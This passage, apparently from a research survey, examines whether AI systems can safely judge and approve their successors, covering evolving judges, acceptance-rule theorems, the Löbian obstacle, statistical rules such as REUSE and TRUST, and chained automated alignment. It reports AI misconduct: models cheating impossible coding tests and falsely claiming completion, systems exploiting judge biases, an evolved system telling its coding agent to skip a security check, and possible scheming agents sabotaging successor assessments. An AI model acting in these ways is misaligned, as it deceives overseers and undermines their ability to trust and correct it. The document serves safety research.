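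The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A judge and the successor it trains start from the same model, so the effect could also occur there. However, students in the experiments learned by imitating a teacher's text, while self-rewarding models learn from choices between answers. The experiments show that inspecting the training data may not be enough to rule out inherited faults, but they don't show that self-trained judges acquire them.

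### How often do researchers keep an outside reference?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined papers on recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements are supposed to help it improve further. Their search closed in October 2026 and found 90 studies that tested such a loop and described it in those terms. In 34 of them, an AI judge or the system's own verdict helped decide which changes to keep.

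In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests during the run. Eight of these did not report a fixed external reference for those changes. The table shows who or what graded the final result in all 90 studies.

| Final grader | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended or mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program, simulator or environment | 33 | 0 |
| Reference answers | 24 | 0 |
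| People only | 0 | 1 |
| AI judge from another model family only | 0 | 4 |
| Several kinds of grader | 4 | 15 |
| No test beyond the tasks used in development | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **65** | **25** |

Final tests on new questions can still be misleading if the final grader shares the bias of the judge that guided training. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the error in the measured gain is, on average, λ times the change in the training judge's bias, where λ is the extent to which the final grader shares that bias. Suppose the training judge gives higher scores to confident wording, and the system learns to exploit this for an extra 10 points. If λ is 0.5, the final test overstates the improvement by 5 points on average.

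Trying enough changes can also make a system appear to improve. A loop that tests 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far will keep about four of them on average, if the errors in the scores are independent. If those errors also follow a normal distribution, the final score will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the first. This is one reason to test the result on tasks not used to select changes, as 60% of the studies reported doing.

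That 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding for the audit, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. When they disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, only 45% of the self-described self-improvement studies used such separate tasks. The counts of changing evaluators are also approximate, because they come mostly from coding that no person reviewed individually.

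### Evolving judges and fixed references

A system can learn to exploit a fixed judge's weaknesses, and the judge may be poor at assessing new kinds of work. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let judges evolve alongside the systems they assess. Their program repeatedly edits the code that directs a language model and keeps the versions that score well. Within each stage, one frozen judge scores all the work. At the end of the stage, the program tests that judge against alternatives on a fixed set of items with objective or human labels. If an alternative scores better, it replaces the old judge, and the program discards every score that depended on the old judge so that it doesn't compare scores given under different standards.

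In one experiment, the evolving judges reviewed scientific papers written by AI. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the writer developed with these judges, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed with a fixed judge at similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself, but without it the figures are still about 42% and 26%. No person reviewed the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 86%.

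The results for mathematical proofs depended more on the system's own grader. With that evolved grader on the panel, the evolved proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a system designed by people averaged 4.07. Without it, the evolved writer averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

Evolving the judge helped correct a bias towards AI-written papers. The judge from the baseline method accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier judge had accepted. The resulting judge accepted about 30% of the AI papers and 32% of the human ones. Equal rates are correct only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody established. The new judge was also too strict on the human papers, half of which their original reviewers had accepted, and it was less accurate overall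 than the baseline judge.

The strongest argument for a fixed reference is the need to detect when the judge and the system go wrong together. In RecurSE, 100 human-verified prompts could reveal this when the reward couldn't. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where the feedback is easiest to verify. It ranks formal proof checkers highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) likewise warns that having AI systems evaluate one another adds uncertainty unless the evaluations are anchored to human judgement or performance on real tasks.

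Developers can let the judge evolve while keeping the reference fixed, as Iacob and colleagues did. The judge can then learn to catch new tricks, and the reference limits how far it drifts on familiar cases. But a fixed reference covers only the cases people chose to label. In the paper-writing experiment, the labels were decisions about human-written papers, so a judge could score well on them and still misjudge papers written by AI.

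People could help fill this gap by labelling the new system's work, if they can still do so correctly. Scoring the judge separately on the old and new labels would show whether it has become worse at judging the old work while improving on the new.

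## Can an acceptance rule guarantee that every replacement is an improvement?

An acceptance rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a proposed successor replaces the current system. A rule is *sound* if everything it accepts is an improvement, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. An ideal rule would be both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a rule that rejects every candidate is sound and a rule that accepts every candidate is complete.

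### A candidate that does the opposite

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no fully automatic rule can be both sound and complete for all possible candidates. They treat the current system *p* and the candidate *q* as computer programs. The rule is a third program, which always finishes and returns "accept" or "reject". A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

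Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that any program scoring 1 is an improvement. Then build *q* to do the following:

1. Run the acceptance rule on *p* and *q*.
2. If the rule accepts *q*, output 0.
3. If the rule rejects *q*, output 1.

If the rule accepts *q*, *q* scores 0 and isn't an improvement, so the rule isn't sound. If the rule rejects *q*, *q* scores 1 and the rule has missed an improvement, so it isn't complete. The first step requires *q* to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

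The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as two programs can score differently. Accuracy as an overseer is one such score. The counterexample would be a code reviewer that contains a copy of the company's acceptance test and reviews carelessly if the test would approve the reviewer itself.

Several changes to the rule don't help. The rule could pick one good candidate from a list instead of judging every candidate, but the list can include a candidate whose behaviour depends on the choice. The rule could also use random numbers and be wrong at most a third of the time on any given pair. But a program could then simulate every possible sequence of random numbers and take the majority answer, which would give the perfect rule that the theorem excludes. Keeping the rule secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and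 every decision reveals something about the rule.

The theorem applies only to computer programs, so it doesn't cover a rule that consults a person. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But this exemption doesn't show that people would decide correctly, and a candidate might learn to predict their answers.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result on judging individual candidates is close to Rice's theorem (1953), under which no program can decide every non-trivial question about what other programs do. It is also a worst-case result, so a rule that fails only on contrived candidates could still be right about every candidate a developer ever meets.

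### Rules that the theorem allows

One option is to give up completeness and accept a candidate only if it has a proof that it is better. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will raise its expected performance. The rule is sound if the proof system is, but Moser and colleagues show that any such rule misses infinitely many real improvements. The rule would probably be much more restrictive for overseers than this result suggests, because nobody has a formal definition of good judgement from which to start a proof.

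Another option is to limit the test to finitely many candidates and score only what each does within a fixed time. The rule can then run them all and be both sound and complete, but only for that limited score. The contrary candidate is no longer a counterexample because it scores 0. The rule spends up to the time limit on each candidate, so a candidate that runs the rule inside itself would need more than the allowed time.

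A higher limited score doesn't mean that the true score has risen. In an example based on Moser and colleagues' proof, a system starts out able to do ten tasks correctly, but none within the time limit. Each replacement learns to do one of them quickly and loses the ability to do another, so the limited score rises while the true score falls.

| Replacements so far | Tasks done within the limit | Tasks done too slowly to count | Tasks done in total |
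|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The rule accepts every replacement because the values in the second column keep rising, even though the number of tasks the system can do falls by half. No candidate tried to fool the rule. If the system were a code reviewer, the slow tasks might be flaws that take hours of analysis to find. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

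### The Löbian obstacle

AI theorists encountered a related problem with proofs more than ten years earlier. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

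Suppose a predecessor takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It works in a formal theory *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Its proposed successor follows the same rule with the same theory, but finds proofs faster. The predecessor can't check all the successor's future decisions in advance, so it would like to prove the following for every action *a*:

if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

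This statement is obvious to anyone who trusts *T*, but by Löb's theorem, if *T* can prove it for some action, then *T* can also prove outright that the action is safe. A predecessor that could prove the statement for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves the statement above for some *a*, and add the axiom "*a* is not safe". The enlarged theory can prove that *T* does not prove *a* safe, since otherwise *a* would be safe, contradicting the new axiom. This is equivalent to proving that the new axiom is consistent with *T*, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The new axiom therefore contradicts *T*, so *T*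 already proves *a* safe.

A predecessor with a strong theory can still approve a successor with a slightly weaker one, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that each agent in the sequence then needs a weaker theory than the one before. If the first agent has enough extra axioms for twenty handovers, the twenty-first agent can't approve a successor. Developers want successors that are stronger, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the harder version of the problem as building a successor that is more intelligent than its maker but still trustworthy.

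The proposed workarounds all have drawbacks. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, lists two. An agent could limit its safety proofs to a fixed depth of reasoning, but this fails when a decision needs deeper reasoning. It could also assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but a high probability isn't a proof. The problem remains for systems with limited memory and speed, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem that applies to them.

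*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of what a system may assert, separate from what it can prove. Developers would then have to accept "assertible" as sufficient reason to act. The paper also considers limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. This would keep the trusted part fixed, but in an overseer that part is its judgement, which developers want to improve.

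Changing the logic is another possibility. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Löb's theorem follows from self-referring sentences and three ordinary assumptions about belief. One of these assumptions is that someone who believes "A" and "if A, then B" also believes "B". A logic that avoids the theorem has to give up or weaken at least one of these four things.

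A simpler rule is to accept a successor if there is a proof that its reasoning is sound whenever the predecessor's is. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, which may satisfy people who already trust the predecessor. But the proof gives no protection if the predecessor has a fault.

The obstacle matters most for systems that act only on proofs, which today's AI systems don't do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that recent progress in AI came from statistical learning rather than logic. It also argues that a proof about the outside world must start from assumed probabilities, so such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Developers who choose successors by testing them need a statistical guarantee instead.

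### Twenty useless candidates

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current system. If developers try 20 such candidates, with independent test results, the chance of accepting at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If 100 candidates that are no better than the current overseer each take an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, testing each at the 0.25% level keeps the total risk to at most 5%. For small gains, this stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of items needed to detect a real improvement.

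The correction assumes that developers chose the candidates without using the test results. In practice, they often reuse one test set and design new candidates based on earlier scores, as Liu and colleagues could have done with the 100 prompts they used to decide when to stop training. Even if developers see only whether each candidate was accepted or rejected, they learn something about the test set.

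*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a hidden test that contains a single task, drawn at random from *N* possible tasks. Each candidate can do only one task, and no two can do the same one. With 100 tasks, every candidate has a 1% chance of passing if tested alone. After 50 rejections, the next candidate's chance is 2%, and if all 100 are tested, one is certain to pass. If each candidate faced a freshly drawn task instead, the chance that at least one of the 100 passed would be 63%.

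### REUSE: counting everything that might have happened

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present a rule called REUSE that allows developers to keep using one test set. For tests with right and wrong answers, it works as follows:

1. Before the search begins, testers draw a random set of items from the kind of work the system will do. Nobody may use these items to develop candidates.
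2. In each round, up to *K* candidates and the current system answer all the items. For each candidate, the testers count the items that only the candidate got right and those that only the current system got right.
3. They calculate how likely a fair coin, tossed once for each of these disagreements, would be to favour the candidate at least as often. A candidate passes if this probability is below a threshold. If several pass, the one with the largest measured gain replaces the current system.
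4. Whoever proposes the next candidates learns only which candidate won, if any, and never sees a score.

Because of the last step, the test set can influence later candidates only through the earlier decisions. The number of possible decision histories is limited, and each history determines which candidates come next. The testers can therefore count every candidate that might have reached the test and divide the permitted risk among them.

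If the rule has accepted *p* candidates before round *t*, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ possible histories, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* successful rounds. With eight candidates per round, there are about 80 million ways to reach round 100 with three acceptances. The risk allotted to one comparison is

δ = α ÷ [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

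where α is the permitted risk for the whole run. If α is 5%, δ starts at 0.16% and is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three acceptances. This sounds impossible to satisfy, but the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect is approximately

√(2*d* × ln(2/δ) ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of test items and *d* is the share on which candidate and current system differ. For overseers that disagree on 12% of items, this gives:

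| Test items | Round 1 | Round 100, after three acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |

Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, *every* replacement in the run improves the true average score on the kind of work the test items represent. REUSE also keeps a running lower bound on the total gain since the start. The proof requires strict secrecy about scores and a test set independent of the whole development process. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer looks at which items a candidate failed.

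To test the rule, Sun and colleagues had a small language model propose changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and they did 30 runs for each test set size. They measured real improvement on 50,000 examples that no rule used. The table shows the results with 2,000 test items.

| Rule | Final gain (points) | Replacements per run | False improvements, all runs |
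|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best candidate if it scores higher | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Divide 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE avoided false improvements without a loss in final performance. The simplest rule did just as well in the end, even though almost a fifth of its replacements were no better than what they replaced, because later gains in this task made up for the mistakes. Bad replacements may matter more with overseers, because an overseer that is worse than its predecessor for ten rounds can approve harmful work in that time.

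REUSE's large advantage over equal division is hard to attribute to how it divides the risk. With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, its threshold in round 10 after one acceptance is over 200 times stricter than the equal share. The two rules may have tested different candidates. With 10,000 items, the gap almost disappeared (7.19 points against 6.90).

### TRUST: tolerating some bad replacements

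A rule that avoids every false improvement may be too strict if it also blocks most real ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead presents a rule, TRUST, that limits the share of bad replacements. A replacement counts as bad only if it is worse than its predecessor by at least a tolerated loss ε. Under the rule's assumptions, the expected share of bad replacements among those accepted is at most *q*.

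For each candidate, TRUST keeps a running bet like the one in Li's method for monitoring an AI judge. The bet grows when the candidate does better than the minimum that the tolerated loss allows. The rule accepts the candidate if the bet reaches a threshold. This threshold falls as more replacements are accepted, because one more mistake is then a smaller share of all accepted replacements. With *q* at 30% and the risk divided equally over 30 rounds, a candidate needs a bet of 100 at first, but only 20 after four acceptances. A language model can assign more of the risk to candidates that look promising. If it assigns the risk badly, the rule may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

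TRUST also reuses its test items, and it assumes a limit, set by a number β, on how much reuse can make a bad candidate look better than it is. In the experiments β was 0.01, which corresponds to 2 percentage points on the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the exact value from data. If the effect of reuse exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

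They tested the rule on two reading tests and a programming test, each with two language models. The models stayed the same, while the system around them changed its prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. The table gives averages over the six combinations of test and model, some of which were calculated from the individual results.

| Rule | Final gain (points) | Share of accepted changes that didn't help |
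|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Control the risk separately for each candidate | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Control the risk of any mistake in the run | 0 or 2.8, depending on the test | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

TRUST had a larger final gain than the simple rule of accepting any replacement with a higher score, but the difference is small enough to be chance, since each combination had only five runs. The clearer benefit is that performance almost never fell with TRUST. On average, the largest fall during a run was 0.05 points with TRUST and 5 points with the simple rule. The drawback is that TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements it evaluated.

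The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set *q* to 30% and ε to 10 points, so almost a third of the accepted changes could have been at least 10 points worse without violating the guarantee. Smaller losses don't count. If an overseer that is 95% accurate has five successors, each 9 points worse than the one before, accuracy falls to 50% even though none of the replacements counts as bad under the rule. A developer could prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the original overseer.

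### From the test to real use

REUSE and TRUST estimate how a candidate would do on more items like those in the test, but the real work may differ. Lu gives a rule for choosing successors that includes this difference explicitly. The old and new systems face the same *m* fresh items, and the new one replaces the old only if its average lead is greater than

τ + *b* + √(2 ln(1/δ) ÷ *m*)

Here τ is the gain the developer wants, δ is the permitted risk for this decision, and the allowance *b* is the most by which the test could overstate the gain in real use. If the allowance is large enough, the chance of accepting even one successor that doesn't deliver the desired gain is at most the sum of the permitted risks for all the decisions.

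Suppose a developer wants any gain above zero and allows a 5% total risk of wrongly accepting a candidate across 20 candidates, or 0.25% for each. With 2,000 fresh items per candidate, the last term, which allows for sampling error, is 7.7 points. If the test could also overstate the gain by 3 points, a candidate must lead by 10.7 points. With 20,000 items the last term shrinks to 2.4 points, but the 3 points remain because more items from the same test don't measure how the test differs from real use.

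The developer must use fresh items for every candidate and fix their number beforehand, because adding items until the candidate passes would break the guarantee. Lu also requires a justification for *b* that doesn't come from the test. In his example, the successor gets the best possible result on every test item but is really as bad as possible. A developer who sets *b* to zero becomes more confident of the wrong answer with every item. The correct allowance is so large that the rule can never accept the successor.

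### When the score itself is wrong

All these statistical guarantees assume that the score measures what the developer cares about. This is easy to arrange for the forest program, because someone can look up which trees grow there. An overseer's score is the share of its verdicts that match an answer key, which someone has to supply.

Suppose the answer key comes from an AI judge that is wrong on 10% of yes/no items, and the old overseer is wrong on a different 10%. The proposed successor makes all of the judge's mistakes and is also wrong on another 5% of items.

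| | True accuracy | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Old overseer | 90% | 80% |
| Successor | 85% | 95% |

The successor is 5 points worse but appears 15 points better. With a few thousand items, REUSE would almost certainly accept the successor, and its guarantee would still hold, because the successor does agree with the key more often. If the key came from the old overseer instead, the rule would reject every successor. Lu's allowance could in principle cover such errors, but setting it would require knowing how wrong the key might be.

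A replacement can also change the standard by which developers judge later replacements. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the test measures, and that earlier checks may no longer be valid. They describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a self-improving system encountered contaminated test tasks and learned to tell its coding agent to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean test. Skipping the check helped on the contaminated tasks, so a statistical rule based on those tasks could have accepted the change as a real gain.

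Acceptance rules work for overseers when someone can establish the right verdicts independently, for example by planting errors, using slow expert reviews or waiting for outcomes to become known. The guarantee then covers similar cases, but not those too difficult for anyone except the successor to judge.

On those cases, at least two answer keys may fit everything the developers know, one that counts the successor's disagreements with its predecessor as corrections and one that counts them as mistakes. Lu proves that a system for checking answers can't accept any answer if it must be right under two definitions of "correct" that no answer can satisfy together. By the same reasoning, a rule that must be right under both keys has to reject the successor, however good it is, until someone finds evidence that rules out one key.

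## Can each generation of AI vouch for the next?

When people can't supply the correct verdicts themselves, developers could have the most capable AI system they already trust do much of the research on whether its successor is safe. Once developers accepted the successor, it would do the same for the next system.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a version of this plan in order to criticise it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their version works like this:

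1. Developers build agent 0, an AI system that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that it isn't scheming.
2. Many copies of agent 0 work with human researchers to align agent 1 and gather evidence about whether they have succeeded.
3. The team combines the evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that agent 1 isn't scheming.
4. If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy agent 1, which joins the team that assesses agent 2.

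The steps repeat with each new agent, and people do less of the work each time. At first, people set the research goals and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents write the assessments, and people mostly review them and divide resources between projects.

The plan needs an agent 0 that isn't scheming, because a scheming agent could sabotage the research on its successor. Each step also has to be small enough for agent N to do the research that agent N+1 requires. An agent that will help assess the next one needs good judgement too, because an agent with good intentions and poor judgement could pass every test for scheming and still approve a dangerous successor. Bowkis and colleagues note that the assessment of agent N+1 must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess agent N+2.

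### The basin of good deference

The favourable case is that an AI system with good enough judgement will improve the judgement of its successors. Ryan Greenblatt develops this idea in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He says the first such systems are in a *basin of good deference* if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. This extends an older idea that a corrigible system, which accepts correction and shutdown, would help people make its successors more corrigible.

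Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has compared alignment to a ball in a bowl. The step to a more capable agent nudges the ball. If the nudge is small, the agents' own repair work brings the ball back to the middle, but a hard nudge sends it over the rim.

A toy model shows how the starting point could decide the outcome. Suppose each new agent inherits its predecessor's flaws in judgement and adds 2 new ones. A predecessor with 10 flaws or fewer finds and fixes half of its successor's flaws, while one with more than 10 flaws finds and fixes only a tenth.

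| Generation | Flaws, starting from 6 | Flaws, starting from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 13.6 |
| Long run | 2 | 18 |

A good start isn't enough if the steps are too large. If each new agent adds 12 flaws instead of 2, the series that starts from 6 goes to 9, then 10.5, then 20. These numbers are made up, and nobody can count an agent's flaws in judgement. But any real basin would also need a threshold that the first agent can meet and steps small enough to keep later agents on the right side of it.

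Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but worries more that it will be very hard to reach. He guesses that the first agents would need roughly the abilities and judgement of top human experts in safety research, and would have to maintain both through the equivalent of decades of human work. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting agents that can do this safely for even a month. Given a good start and a modest lead over competitors (he suggests one month), he tentatively gives the agents a greater than 90% chance of managing the risks.

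That estimate is conditional on a good start. If the chance of a good start were 60%, success after a good start would contribute only 54 percentage points to the overall chance of success. For most of the essay, Greenblatt also assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and other things that could make tests misleading, such as tampering with the training data. He thinks ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident in a handover, so his optimism assumes that developers have already solved what may be the hardest problem. He considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time for safety work.

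### Learning to do research that nobody can grade

Two critics of the plan, Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, doubt that developers could get a good first agent at all. Developers want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train agents on their own opinions of research, the agents will learn to repeat those opinions convincingly. Clymer calls this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection.

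In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) replies that graders can judge how an agent reaches its conclusions without knowing the right conclusion. They can check whether it revises its views sensibly given new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. He would use questions on which graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that they don't just reward the agent for agreeing with them. Several agents, each trained slightly differently, would then research and debate important decisions such as whether to deploy a new model.

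Developers could partly check the results by keeping everything after 2020 out of the training data and testing whether the agents forecast later events better than people do and rediscover later research.

Clymer thinks this would take further effort, since agents would plausibly tell people what they want to hear by default. He claims that good research habits will carry over to much harder questions if the agents aren't seriously misaligned to start with, and if they watch one another for signs of slipping and correct any they find. The situation would then be no worse than if people did the research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar scenario, in which an aligned replacement for human researchers solves the remaining problems.

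Commenters on Clymer's essay objected that training agents to look well-intentioned will make them look that way whatever their real intentions. They also said that an agent might be able to tell original research from questions that people know how to grade, and behave differently. Finally, they said that critics use "slop" to mean work with subtle faults that is hard to distinguish from good work, and that a grader who watches only the reasoning could also miss those faults. Clymer answered this last objection by saying that agents trained to look for subtle faults would find the ones people would have found. If so, the agents would do as well as people but could still miss faults that people miss.

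### How much tests can show

Greenblatt expects behavioural tests, which judge agents by what they do, to give developers a decent signal for improving the agents, but not a high level of assurance.

He suggests several kinds of tests. Developers could have agents do research in a field that people understand better, after removing the field's known results from the training data. They could also ask agents to reproduce unpublished research, give them trial projects, or offer them an easy chance to cheat. But after a handover, the agents would work on questions that people can't check, at a scale nobody has tried. Some of their tasks, such as building a more capable AI, would be too dangerous to include in a test. Checking the result of a conceptual project that would take people years could itself take many months or even years.

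Developers could test how much an agent's behaviour depends on the quality of its supervision. They could train one agent with ten-minute reviews of its work and another with day-long reviews, then judge both with month-long reviews. If the first agent did much worse, an agent trained with the best reviews people can manage would probably fall short on work too hard for those reviews. If both did equally well, developers would have some reason to expect good results on such work, though they would still be extrapolating.

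### How an honest assessment can go wrong

Bowkis and colleagues also set scheming aside, but they are less hopeful. They argue that even without sabotage, the research could produce a safety assessment that looks sound and passes human review but is badly wrong. This is worse than failing to find a way to align the next agent, because developers would at least know about that failure.

The argument starts from *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because it is hard to write down what makes an answer correct, but it isn't hard to supervise, because people do it reliably.

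Deciding what a test result shows about alignment is one such task. Researchers can't safely test an agent by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much each result shows about the agent itself.

Scientists have often misjudged such questions, and later experiments have usually corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. With AI, a single overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to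 verify".

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that much experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. A reader's comment on the paper draws a less hopeful contrast with research on making AI more capable, where success has objective measures, such as revenue, and researchers can recover from a failure and try again.

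Human research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's errors to be harder to find. One reason is that reviewers catch more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones. Suppose agents write 100 papers spoiled by an obvious error and 20 spoiled by a subtle one. If reviewers catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, 10 papers with obvious errors and 18 with subtle ones remain. The reviewers have removed more than three-quarters of the bad papers, but the share of bad papers with subtle errors has risen from 17% to 64%. If the agents then learn from the reviewers' verdicts, they will learn to avoid obvious errors much faster than subtle ones.

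Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test can tell from the filename that it is being tested. This mistake is easy to fix, but only once someone notices it. Agents may also produce research faster than people can review it carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

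The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for the other mechanisms, because experiments have shown models learning to exploit flawed rewards. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own reports of misconduct on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Many current errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch. The claim that they will become harder to catch as the work gets more difficult is a prediction.

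### Three checks with the same blind spot

An assessment can be wrong even if every piece of evidence in it is right. Suppose a successor has a dangerous fault, and each of three checks misses such a fault 10% of the time. If the checks err independently, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot and always miss the same faults, all three miss it 10% of the time.

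Suppose a sound successor always passes, and developers thought there was a 20% chance of such a fault before the checks. After three passes, the chance of a fault is about 1 in 4,000 if the checks are independent, and about 1 in 41 if they share a blind spot. The checks' results and error rates are the same in both cases.

Developers usually won't know which case they are in. The middle column below assumes a 10% chance that all the checks share one blind spot and a 90% chance that they are independent.

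| Number of checks | Chance that all miss the fault, if independent | With a 10% chance of a shared blind spot | With a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

After the third check, more checks of the same kind hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk is that they all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so all ten could be wrong if the theory is wrong.

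Checks on a new overseer can miss the same faults because of what they share. Copies of an agent have the same weights and training, human reviewers have the same biases, and research projects use the same assumptions and methods. Comparing the checks two at a time may not reveal the problem. If each of three checks misses 10% of faults, and both checks in any pair miss 1%, every pair looks independent. But all three could still miss the same 1%, ten times the 0.1% expected if the three were independent.

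The dependence can also change suddenly. If several papers assume that an agent can't manipulate its own training, they may all become unreliable at once when a new agent can.

This problem also arises outside AI. A commenter on a forum summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared it to bank models from before the 2008 financial crisis. Those models estimated how closely mortgage defaults were linked, using data from years when house prices had only risen. Safety engineers have studied arguments that support one claim with several kinds of evidence, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that diverse evidence is not necessarily independent.

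*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that when a calculation wrongly assumes independence, nothing in the result reveals the mistake. Its method measures the dependence, but each measurement applies only to one set of model versions, so under the chain-of-generations plan, developers would have to measure again at every replacement.

Nobody has a complete method for combining the evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating the maximum confidence that each kind of evidence can justify, but leaves open how to combine those limits. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another but can include only the links that someone thought of.

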